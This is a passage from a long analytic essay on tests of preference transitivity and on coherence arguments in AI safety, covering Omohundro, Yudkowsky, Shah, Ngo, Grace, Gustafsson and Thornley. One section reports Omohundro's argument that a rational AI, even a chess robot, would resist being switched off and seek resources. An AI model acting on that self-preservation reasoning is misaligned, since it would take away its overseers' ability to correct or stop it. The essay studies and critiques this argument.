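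He does point to one student in the Illinois experiment whose choices closely resemble those of Tversky's subjects. With the updated versions of Tversky's gambles, this student chose a over b 90 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent and c over d 80 per cent, yet chose d over a 80 per cent of the time. The full cycle appeared in twelve of the twenty repetitions. If the choices were independent and the student transitive, the probability of so many would be at most 0.008. But with eighteen students and five ways to pick four gambles from five, one such result isn't very surprising. The triangle test found no significant violation for this student.

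Birnbaum suspects that some of Tversky's cycles were real, but doubts that people produced them by comparing gambles one feature at a time. His evidence is a pair of choices. In the first, about 95 per cent of people preferred a 5 per cent chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25 to a 5 per cent chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25. In the second, the chance of the larger prize was 95 per cent in both gambles, and only 7 per cent preferred the gamble with prizes of $4.25 and $3.25. Someone who compares one feature at a time should ignore a chance that both gambles share, so changing it shouldn't affect the choice. Birnbaum thinks that people combine chances and prizes, but sometimes see two discs showing nearly equal chances as the same.

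The two camps also disagree about whether repeated choices are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that they are, and put other gambles between repetitions to make this plausible. Birnbaum found that for fifteen of their eighteen students, answers from distant repetitions were less alike than answers from close ones, which suggests that the students' rankings gradually changed during the experiment. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that the tests of independence in Birnbaum's later work had unknown rates of false alarms and gave different results when repeated on the same person.

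More recent work offers new evidence for cyclic preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's lottery task, in which many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways that a model of feature-by-feature comparison predicts. A person whose rankings vary could also violate the condition, as the adviser does. But her rankings would have to vary in a particular way to produce the predicted cycle, whereas the feature-by-feature model explains why the cycle runs in that direction.

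### Jays, fruit flies and useful cycles

Biologists have tested whether animals choose transitively between food sources, mates or nest sites. The strongest sign of a violation in the 2011 reassessment came from Thomas Waite's study of gray jays, which had reported intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues found that four of his twelve birds violated the triangle inequalities significantly. If each bird had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, four or more false positives would occur in about two of every thousand such experiments. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that violations overall are no more common than chance would produce, but the jay results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

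Other species appear more orderly. Song and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Arbuthnott and colleagues, which found that fruit flies make transitive choices of mates. Davidson would not have counted any of these animal studies as evidence about preference, but if preferences are dispositions to choose, jays' choices test transitivity just as well as students' choices do.

A cycle in an animal's choices need not be a defect. Suppose a bird can feed at three sites. Site X has the most food, then Y, then Z. Site Y has the best cover, then Z, then X. Site Z has the most water, then X, then Y. If the bird goes by food when it is hungry, by cover when a hawk is near and by water when it is thirsty, it has the same three rankings as the adviser. If each condition holds a third of the time, the bird usually chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is a cycle. Yet every choice meets its most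 urgent need, and a bird that stuck to one ranking might starve or be eaten.

Tversky himself defended intransitive choice on the grounds that comparing options one feature at a time saves effort and usually gives a good approximation to what a person wants. This defence doesn't depend on changing needs. In his gambles, someone who follows the rule and takes the larger prize in neighbouring pairs gives up only 6 to 12 cents in expected value each time. Between a and e, where the difference is 37 cents, someone following the same rule chooses the better gamble.

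The approximation is safe only if nobody arranges the options to exploit it. Tversky admitted that his experiments did this, and described a car salesman who does the same. A customer means to buy the basic model for $2,089. She agrees to power steering because $78 seems negligible beside the price of the car, then to a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. After several more extras the price is $2,593, and she realises that she would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all of them. Tversky accepted the money pump as an argument for transitivity, but doubted that people who use such approximations are necessarily irrational, because weighing every option fully takes effort.

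### Which assumption a failure refutes

Every test described here combines transitivity with a bridge assumption about how preferences lead to choices. If the choices fail the test, at least one of the two is false, but the result alone doesn't show which. Someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment could fail any of these tests.

| What the experimenter tests | Bridge assumption | How a transitive person could fail |
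|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | She prefers whatever she chooses more than half the time. | Her ranking varies, like the adviser's. |
| Triangle inequality | Every choice follows a strict ranking, without slips, and the pair on offer doesn't affect which ranking she has. | She always ranks X above Y above Z, but slips in 10 per cent of choices between X and Y, 10 per cent between Y and Z, and 30 per cent between X and Z. |
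| Patterns of answers within a block | Her preferences last for the whole block, and her slips are independent. | Her ranking changes partway through each block. |

An experimenter can often test the bridge assumption separately, as Birnbaum did for slips and drift. With the jays, the experimenter could feed every bird to the same level before each choice and present the pairs in random order. If the cycles then disappeared, hunger or the order of the trials would probably explain them. If they persisted, it would be harder to attribute them to a faulty bridge assumption and more reasonable to conclude that the birds' dispositions are intransitive.

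Someone who holds the conceptual reading will always blame the bridge assumption. This position is substantive only if he also says which part of the assumption failed, because he can then predict the result of a further experiment. For example, if he says that a jay's ranking changed between trials, he should expect the cycles to weaken when the experimenter shortens the gaps between them. If he finds a new excuse whenever such a prediction fails, he is like someone who splits Herb's shares into as many options as it takes to remove the cycle.

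On the empirical reading, either assumption may be at fault, and the conclusion depends largely on which one an experimenter doubts first. Regenwetter and colleagues give up transitivity only if the evidence of a violation is "beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard is sensible for rejecting a theory that has worked well, but it is less suitable for finding out whether a particular agent is transitive, because an agent with cyclic preferences can pass the test.

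## Coherence arguments enter AI safety, 2007 to 2023

Writers on AI safety took up the axioms in 2007 to predict the behaviour of machines that nobody had built, so they had no observed choices to test the axioms against. They relied instead on what is called a coherence argument: others can exploit an agent that violates the axioms, and a capable machine would avoid being exploited, so advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser.

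### Omohundro's self-improving machines

Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on AI that could improve itself, gave an early version of the coherence argument in a September 2007 talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He granted that the rational agent of economics is a poor model of people, but predicted that it would be a much better model of AI. He also thought it hard to show that a system with a complicated history must obey any list of axioms, so he asked what a system would lose by breaking them. He used "vulnerability" to mean anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and energy driving in circles.

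His argument has four steps:

1. An AI system has goals and acts to achieve them.
2. A system with no vulnerabilities behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.
3. A system that can change its own design has an incentive to remove its vulnerabilities, if this isn't too expensive.
4. So self-improving systems will come to behave as expected-utility maximisers.

The first step is Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system. He presented the second as a theorem, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms, so he also needed to prove that anyone who breaks an axiom is open to a loss. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales later criticised arguments of this kind. In the third step, he moved from mathematics to a prediction about what a machine would notice about itself and what it would then do.

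Omohundro supported the prediction by contrasting self-improvement with evolution. A male bird once mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours a day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit if bumpers had been common while the species evolved, but it removes only the mistakes that animals actually make. He thought a self-improving system would look for every possible mistake in advance.

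In a talk of March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he repeated that the incentive to be rational might take too many resources to follow, but then proceeded "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". He concluded from this assumption that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he called such tendencies drives, and said that sufficiently advanced systems will have them unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These conclusions depend on the robot's goal as well as on the axioms. A robot that ranked being switched off above everything else could satisfy all four axioms and would not resist.

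### Yudkowsky's dominated strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, set out a fuller version in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He starts with a money pump like the one Davidson and his colleagues used on Mr S. A man with cyclic tastes in pizza toppings pays a penny for the first of three exchanges and ends up with the slice he started with. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because the man could have kept the slice and the penny.

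Someone can also lose out even if her stated preferences contain no cycle. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade, no matter how much she values oranges. Yudkowsky points out that no fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all her trades.

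His argument for independence uses a version of Allais's choices. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose a player with these preferences is about to watch a coin toss. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million if a switch is set to A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is set to B. The switch starts at A.

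1. Before the toss, A gives her a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. She pays a penny to move the switch to B.
2. The coin lands tails. A now gives her $1 million for certain, so she pays another penny to move it back.

She could have left the switch alone and kept her two cents. Yudkowsky admits that none of these examples is a proof. He calls them intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and relies on a large family of published mathematical results for the proofs.

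He argues from these that an agent follows dominated strategies unless its choices fit some set of probabilities and utilities. A sufficiently powerful machine won't follow dominated strategies in ways that people can see, so it will look to us, at least roughly, like an expected-utility maximiser.

The examples support a norm by showing why certain ways of trading are bad by a person's own standards, and much of the essay is advice on how to make decisions. The claim about powerful machines is a prediction. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, quotes Yudkowsky's reason for it, which is that optimisation strong and general enough to remove dominated behaviour should also remove any violation simple enough for people to predict. That reason is a claim about how powerful machines come about, which no theorem about preferences could establish.

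Yudkowsky's conclusion is also more modest than Omohundro's. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and concludes only that people won't be able to spot the failures. But people can't predict what an agent will do just because they can't predict its mistakes. A beginner, for example, can't tell where a chess master will go wrong, and anything she can predict about the game depends on knowing that the master is trying to win.

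### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah developed this distinction between coherence and goals in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He pointed out that whatever an agent does, it maximises some utility function. Shah's own example gives the agent 1 at each moment for taking the action it would in fact take, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for any other action. A simpler function gives 1 to the complete history that the agent produces and 0 to every other history.

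Ngo gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If we simplify the example so that in each city she can only buy the next ticket or stop for good, there are four possible histories. The table gives two utility functions over them.

| Complete history | Money spent | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in San Francisco | $0 | 0 | 0 |
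| Stops in San Jose | $50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops in Berkeley | $100 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns to San Francisco | $150 | 1 | 0 |

The function u describes what she did. Under u, the expected utility of a lottery over these histories is simply the probability that it gives her the full circle, so she ranks lotteries by that probability. All four axioms hold:

- *Completeness and transitivity* hold because probabilities are numbers, and numbers form a single order.
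- *Independence* holds because if two lotteries are each mixed with the same chance of a third, the one with the higher probability of a full circle still has the higher probability.
- *Continuity* holds because by mixing a more probable circle with a less probable one, we can get any probability in between.

She also maximises expected utility each time she pays, since stopping at any point would give her a utility of 0. The $150 is no longer a loss by her own standards, because she ranks the history in which she spends it above all others.

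Suppose she has reached Berkeley, and an observer wants to predict whether she will buy the third ticket. Her first two purchases fit both utility functions, but she will buy the ticket if her utility function is u and won't if it is v. Knowing that she satisfies the axioms doesn't help the observer predict which she will do, because she satisfies them either way. If she had never left San Francisco, a third utility function would have fitted her staying there.

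This is the extreme case of the option-splitting that made Maurice's and Herb's preferences transitive. If every option is a complete history, an agent gets only one, so no two purchases can contradict each other.

How well u describes the traveller depends on what "preference" means. If a preference is only a pattern in past choices, u is as good as any other function that fits them, but if it is a judgement or a lasting disposition, u can be wrong. Suppose someone in Berkeley offers her a free seat home as well as the $50 ticket. The one history to which u gives 1 doesn't include this offer, so according to u she doesn't care which she takes. If she would reliably take the free seat, u misdescribes her. A defender who writes a new function after each of her choices is only recording her choices.

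Shah argued against the claim that an intelligent agent must have goals. His counterexamples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". Both maximise some utility function, but neither seems to pursue a goal, and Shah found it hard to attribute any preferences to the robot. He thought such an agent could even be intelligent, if part of it predicted the world accurately without influencing its actions. He agreed that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about people rather than a consequence of the axioms. He also expected a system with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down is probably simple.

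So Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's predictions need a further premise about what the machine cares about. If it cares about where it ends up and how much money it has left, the circular trip is a waste. Shah's objection does not rule out that AI systems will have such preferences, but anyone who claims they will needs evidence about how people build these systems.

### Axioms for a moment, behaviour over time

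One could try to rule out functions like u by requiring that utility attach to states of the world at a single time, such as being in San Francisco with $150, rather than to histories. The traveller's circle then counts against her, because she ends up where she started with less money. Ngo argues that the axioms don't justify this requirement. They restrict an agent's preferences at one moment among mutually exclusive outcomes. After one of those outcomes happens, the agent's other preferences may change. For example, someone who has just won $1 million will probably care less about other prizes. No coherence theorem rules out an agent changing its utility function over time, although Ngo accepts that a very capable AI would probably keep the one it has.

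The requirement also excludes ordinary goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. There may be no moment at which the state of the world shows whether she has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just the last note while falsely believing he played the rest.

The traveller also does not return to exactly the state she left, because she is older and remembers the trip. If her utility function can depend on such details, no sequence of purchases can show that her preferences form a cycle. We usually ignore these details. For example, we call a man inconsistent if he refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, even though he now remembers refusing. But no axiom forbids an agent from caring a great deal about that memory. To make a testable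 claim, Yudkowsky would have to say that machines will look coherent when we sort outcomes by the features that people find important, and the theorems give no reason to expect that. Ngo would therefore rather drop coherence as a predictor and ask directly whether a system pursues goals. He later wrote that he was no longer confident in his definitions of coherence over time, but stood by the broad argument.

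Psychologists had the same difficulty with people, who never face exactly the same choice twice, but they still tested transitivity. They assumed that certain differences between trials didn't matter, and checked that assumption where they could. Researchers can do the same with an AI system if they decide which features count before they see what it does. So Ngo's objection prevents us from deducing in advance whether a machine is coherent in some respect, but we can still find out by testing it.

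### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour is compatible with maximising some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what machines will do. Disadvantages for incoherent agents could make some kinds of behaviour rarer without ruling any out, just as dark clouds make a dry afternoon less likely but still possible.

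She also objects that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. In her example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the argument is over. Grace thinks a single agent can likewise have conflicting parts that an observer would miss, and that the conflict can make the agent change.

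Her more realistic case is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer can find a utility function that fits these purchases, perhaps one that gives weight to the prime factors of the price. But if the program is driven by preferences for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, whatever function fits its purchases.

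Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to more coherent machines. The agent may reform itself, its makers or its training may correct it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. She guesses that a reformed agent will resemble the original but with less internal conflict. For example, if it used to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to want one exact sequence of trades. She also guesses that it will pursue goals more effectively, since it no longer works against itself.

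Grace's claim is a cautious version of the empirical reading of the axioms. She says that advanced AI faces some pressure towards coherence, not that it will be coherent, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. She also limits the claim to systems that already have something like preferences.

### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to change

Grace assumes that an incoherent agent would want to reform, but adds that it isn't clear that it should by its own lights. An example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she was the main author, makes the problem easier to see. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and pays a cent for each swap:

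apple → quince, less 1 cent → pear, less 2 cents → apple, less 3 cents.

The agent prefers the apple it started with to the same apple less 3 cents, so it has a reason to dislike the result. But it also preferred what it got at each of the three steps, so it has three reasons to be pleased. As AI Impacts points out, it might even infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good. Or it might stop minding about the 3 cents, and then the loss would give it no reason to give up the cycle. To predict that it will give up the cycle, we have to assume that it cares more firmly about money than about the differences between fruits. This is an assumption about the agent, though a plausible one if the agent can spend the money on other things it wants.

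Suppose that it does decide to reform, and changes as little as possible by reversing a single preference. There are three ways to do this:

- apple ≻ pear ≻ quince;
- pear ≻ quince ≻ apple;
- quince ≻ apple ≻ pear.

Each removes the cycle but ranks a different fruit first. So even if the pressure towards coherence is strong, and Grace is right to guess that reformed agents stay close to their original preferences, that doesn't determine which fruit this agent will want most.

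An AI's makers can push it in yet another direction, towards its owner's preferences, for reasons that have little to do with the axioms. Grace imagines an AI that will pay $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays. Its preferences are consistent, because it really does value red balls more on that day, but its owner, who wouldn't pay $13, still has a reason to change it.

### Evidence for the pressure

AI Impacts lists conditions for an agent to make its own preferences coherent. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which may be a relation among very many preferences. Its realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. It must respond to the prospect of loss by becoming more coherent rather than by ceasing to mind the loss. It must also be able to change its own preferences. None of these conditions follows from the axioms, so researchers would have to check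 each one in real systems.

Evidence about whether people become more consistent is mixed. Davidson and Carlsmith's subjects became almost perfectly consistent over six sessions, although nobody was exploiting them, and Savage changed his answer to Allais's problem on reflection. But Grace notes that people in general still give Allais's answers after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She doesn't think this settles much about machines, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution far longer, and because people may have benefited from being inconsistent.

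For AI, the most direct evidence would come from varying exploitation, the supposed cause of coherence. An experimenter could train two copies of a system on the same tasks, but let other agents exploit preference cycles in only one copy's training environment. If exploitation produces coherence, that copy should end up with fewer cycles. She would also need to test both copies on options that neither met in training. If the exploited copy is more coherent only on familiar options, training has the same limit as the evolution that left Omohundro's bird flying into the bumper. His prediction requires the improvement to carry over to new options. To test self-reform, she could instead show a system its own cycles and record which preferences it revises, if any, and whether the changes last.

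A correlation between capability and coherence would be weaker evidence, because larger systems also differ in their training data and in how closely they imitate people who think one ought to be consistent. But if preference cycles stayed as common while systems became much more capable, that could still count against the prediction, because the pressure would have to be weak or offset by something else.

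### Values that stay malleable

Some writers expect capable systems to stay incoherent by Omohundro's standard. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the pseudonymous author DragonGod uses "strong coherence" for a system whose decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single, fixed utility function over states of the world. People and other animals don't fit this description, and DragonGod doubts that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, will produce systems that do.

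The alternative comes from shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's hypothesis about how values form. In this theory, a value is an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts, and reinforcement strengthens or weakens it. DragonGod's evidence is that fear, play, friendship and love probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet animals don't seem to value them as means to reproduction. Natural selection for one thing produced many separate values, so training for one thing might do the same. This is evidence against the idea that a system adopts whatever goal it was selected for, but weaker evidence about how well the resulting values fit together. DragonGod describes the whole case as low-confidence speculation.

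Values of this kind need not violate the axioms. The bird that feeds wherever its most urgent need is met has a transitive ranking at every moment, and if we include its hunger and any nearby hawks in the description of its options, it may have one ranking throughout. But its ranking of feeding sites alone changes with context, so an observer who assumed a fixed one would often predict the wrong choice. DragonGod can therefore accept a limited form of the pressure Grace describes, in which an agent may learn not to waste what it currently cares about without replacing its many values with one function. One commenter on the essay expects this, and adds that an agent would resist becoming a maximiser in every respect because that would conflict with its existing preferences.

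The two views lead to different predictions about training. If DragonGod is right, a system could become very good at avoiding waste within each context while its priorities still varied between contexts. If capable systems end up strongly coherent, that variation should shrink as they improve. DragonGod asks for such studies, including demonstrations that systems become more coherent as they grow larger or train longer, and close examination of the internal workings of game-playing systems such as AlphaStar.

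Other commenters reply that an agent with malleable values could still build a maximiser, for example by placing a capable mind inside a program that scores plans and always carries out the highest-scoring one. DragonGod answers that nobody knows how to design a competent maximiser, because people can produce sophisticated systems only by training and similar kinds of search. If the commenters are right, strongly coherent machines may appear even if no learned system becomes one, but they would appear because someone chose to build them, not because incoherence leaves agents worse off.

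## Exploitation arguments as predictions, 2022 to 2024

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both relied on the claim that anyone who breaks an axiom is open to a sure loss, but neither proved it for all four axioms. Between 2022 and 2024, several writers examined this claim, some to see whether it supports norms of rationality and others to see whether it helps predict what machines will do.

### Gustafsson's case for the norms

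In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the fullest defence of the axioms as requirements of rationality. He argues for them in a fixed order because most of his arguments rely on axioms he has already defended.

| Axiom | Other axioms the argument uses | What he shows about a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | None | She pays for something she could have kept for free. |
| Transitivity | Completeness | The same. |
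| Independence | Completeness and transitivity | The same. |
| Continuity | The other three | She pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in her chances. |

The trades have to work on someone who knows about all of them in advance, since losing to a better-informed trader isn't necessarily irrational. The pump that Davidson and his colleagues described doesn't meet this condition. If Mr S. looks ahead, he takes the first trade and refuses the second. He then has the associate professorship less $25, which he prefers to the job he started with.

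Gustafsson therefore uses a pump in which the victim pays at the start. Suppose Mr S. holds the full professorship, a, and still prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. He knows that the department head will make up to three offers and will stop if he accepts one.

1. He can pay $25 and keep a.
2. If he refuses, he can swap a for b.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap a for c.

He reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer he would take c, because he prefers it to a. So at the second offer he is choosing between b and c, and would take b. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between a less $25 and b, and he pays the $25. Yet he could have kept a without paying by refusing all three offers.

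The same device works against a player who makes Allais's choices. Yudkowsky's player paid to move a switch and then paid to move it back, which she could have avoided by looking ahead. Suppose instead that the switch starts at B, which gives her a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. She knows that if the coin lands tails she will move it to A, for the certain $1 million, so leaving the switch unlocked gives her a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, which she likes less. She therefore pays a penny before the toss to lock the switch at B, although she could have had the same chance for free by never touching it.

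These arguments assume that the agent correctly predicts her own later choices and that her preferences stay the same. They assume that what it is rational for her to choose at each point depends only on the options still open to her. They also assume that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free, and that preferences that would force someone to do this in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

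The last assumption makes it irrelevant whether anyone will ever meet such a trader. Gustafsson accepts this and says his argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But likelihood matters for predicting what a machine will be like, because a machine could have cyclic preferences for years and never receive the series of offers that would exploit them.

### Thornley's search for a theorem

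In 2023 Elliott Thornley argued that writers on AI safety had been appealing to coherence theorems that don't exist. He defined a coherence theorem as one which establishes that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley went through the cited theorems and found that none meets his definition.

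| Theorem | What it establishes | What the coherence argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey | If preferences satisfy certain axioms, expected utility represents them. | A link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose for certain. | Any constraint on preferences |
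| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions work like probabilities. | Both of the above |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero. | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Omohundro had tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that preferences without cycles must rank every option. He also overlooked continuity.

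Thornley also objects to the step from norms to machines. Philosophers who use money pumps conclude that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom, whereas writers on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy it. That step assumes that advanced agents will be rational in the relevant sense, which turns each of Gustafsson's assumptions into a claim about machines. For example, he assumes that what an agent has given up is irrelevant to what she ought to do now. The corresponding prediction is that a machine's choices won't depend on what it has given up. That could easily be false of a machine with a memory, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

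### The egg and the album

Completeness matters most here, because an agent with even one preferential gap doesn't maximise expected utility. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump for such agents in 1997. To use Thornley's objects, suppose a collector owns a Fabergé egg (A) and could have her long-lost wedding album (B) instead, and has a gap between the two. Let A− be the egg less a dollar. She prefers A to A−, but a dollar is too little to settle the comparison with the album, so she has a gap between A− and B as well. She knows that she will receive two offers:

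1. to swap A for B;
2. if she accepts, to swap B for A−.

She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

Mr S.'s preferences forced him to pay, but hers only allow it. Thornley points out that she can protect herself with a simple policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she refuses A−, so she ends up with the egg or the album but never the egg less a dollar.

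The policy would be a poor defence if it sometimes made her act against her preferences. Thornley proves that it doesn't, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own choices. Suppose she can take X now or go on to choose between Y and Z. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out Y, because Y is worse than X, and left her with Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, so she would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X and taken X.

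If she can always keep what she holds, she doesn't need to know the offers in advance. A problem would arise only if she preferred a new offer to what she holds but liked it less than something she had turned down. She would then also like what she holds less than the thing she turned down, and someone who follows the policy and otherwise accepts whatever she prefers never gets into that position.

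Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which he thinks does force the collector to pay. It exploits her caution. In the two-offer version, he argues, she ought to refuse the first swap, because going ahead might leave her with something worse than the egg and can't get her anything she prefers to it. Now let A−− be the egg less two dollars and B− the album less a dollar, and suppose that these small losses don't settle any comparison between egg and album. She starts with the egg and faces up to four choices:

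1. take A− and stop, or go on;
2. take A−− and stop, or go on;
3. take B and stop, or go on;
4. take A or B−.

At the fourth choice she might take either option, since she has a gap between them. So at the third choice, going on might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. If she is cautious, she takes B. At the second choice she might take either A−− or B. So at the first choice, going on might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A−. She therefore takes A−, although she could have kept the egg for free.

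Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. An agent who follows it won't take A−− after passing up A−, or B− after passing up B. If she goes on at the first choice, she therefore ends up with A or B. Neither is worse than A−, so caution no longer gives her a reason to pay.

Gustafsson considers a closely related policy, on which an agent sticks to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but he denies that it does. He argues that even if the collector had planned to keep the egg, she would make no mistake by taking B− at the fourth choice. B− is worse than B, but B is no longer available, and what she gave up earlier should not affect her choice now.

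This doesn't support the prediction, though it may be right about rationality. Gustafsson argues only that she is rationally permitted to take B−. An agent that reliably takes A at that point chooses nothing it disprefers and never pays the dollar. If a machine's makers wanted to stop it losing money to such traders, they could fill the gaps in its preferences or make it remember what it had refused, and the pump gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. But a system that starts each negotiation with no record of earlier offers can't follow the policy, whereas a complete and transitive ranking would protect it without any record. The pump is therefore better evidence about agents that don't remember earlier offers than about agents in general.

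Thornley adds that if the argument for completeness fails, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms fail too, because they assume completeness. That is true of the full axioms, but two of Gustafsson's weaker results don't use completeness. They are that strict preferences shouldn't form a cycle, and that someone who prefers A to B shouldn't prefer a lottery containing B to the same lottery with A in its place. These results still count against Mr S. and Yudkowsky's player, whether or not they have incomplete preferences elsewhere.

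### Attempts to supply the theorem

One reply is to restore the missing conditions. The best candidate for this is the complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky's essay had named as one of the serious results behind his examples. With the theorem's conditions stated, the claim is that an agent with complete and transitive preferences either acts as if it maximised expected utility for some set of probabilities, or follows a dominated policy.

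For example, a shopkeeper might have to decide what to stock before she knows tomorrow's weather. The table gives the utility of each result.

| Stock | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 10 |
| Hats | 4 | 4 |

If she tosses a coin between umbrellas and sunglasses, her expected utility is 5 whatever the weather, so stocking hats is dominated. Stocking hats also never maximises expected utility, whatever the probability of rain p, because umbrellas yield 10p, sunglasses yield 10(1 − p), and the larger of the two is always at least 5.

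Nobody disputes this theorem, and it connects expected utility with avoidable loss. But we can fill in the table only if the shopkeeper ranks all the results, because otherwise we have no numbers to enter. Completeness is therefore a separate assumption about the machine, and it needs support from something other than the theorem.

Rohin Shah objected that Thornley's definition was too narrow. He argued that every theorem has conditions, and that any plain-English description of one leaves some of them out. He agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but didn't think it was reasonable to read earlier writers as claiming that one did. Thornley had contrasted theorems with money-pump arguments, which depend on substantive assumptions. He replied to Shah that the "if" part of a theorem isn't an assumption in this sense, since the theorem is true whether or not the condition holds.

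Both points are fair, and the dispute is partly about words. An author can safely leave out a condition that every reader would grant, but completeness isn't one, because whether advanced machines will have gaps in their preferences is part of what the argument is supposed to settle.

Shah also offered a small theorem. Suppose for any two worlds v and w, an agent would pay at most P(v,w) to switch from v to w, where a negative number means others would have to pay it. The agent is open to a money pump if its prices around some closed loop of worlds add up to more than zero. If no such loop exists, and the agent would pay something to go from u to v and from v to w, then P(w,u) must be negative. For example, an agent that would pay $2 for the first switch and $3 for the second must demand at least $5 to go back to u.

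As Thornley replied, this rules out cycles but doesn't establish expected utility maximisation. Shah suggested that the theorem assumes completeness because P gives a price for every switch, but such prices can represent a preference gap. Suppose the collector would demand $50 to swap the egg for the album, and the same to swap back. She wouldn't make either swap for free, so on a natural reading of the prices she ranks neither item at least as high as the other. Her prices add up to −$100, and nobody can money-pump her. Shah's theorem is therefore consistent with Thornley's view that an agent can have gaps and still be safe from exploitation.

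John Wentworth put forward another toy theorem in 2024. It concerns an agent moving through a finite set of states, where each action leads to one definite next state. The agent's action depends only on the time and its current state, and only its final state is assigned a value. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if all final states have equal value.

Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a hall and a study, each one step from the others, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, staying is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as each of the other rooms. The same reasoning applies when it starts in the hall or the study, so all three rooms must have equal value, and the robot isn't pursuing any goal about where it ends up.

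This answers Shah's earlier point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because it specifies what can have value before anyone looks at the behaviour. But it attaches value to a single moment, and Ngo had objected that the axioms don't justify this. A robot that values a quiet day, rather than ending it in a particular room, could have a good reason to stay put. The theorem also assigns every final state a number, which again assumes completeness. A robot with preferential gaps between all three rooms might also stay put, and it would never end up in a room it liked less than one it could have reached. So the theorem identifies behaviour that no ranking of the rooms explains, apart from complete indifference, but it doesn't establish that the robot loses anything.

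### Bales's three premises

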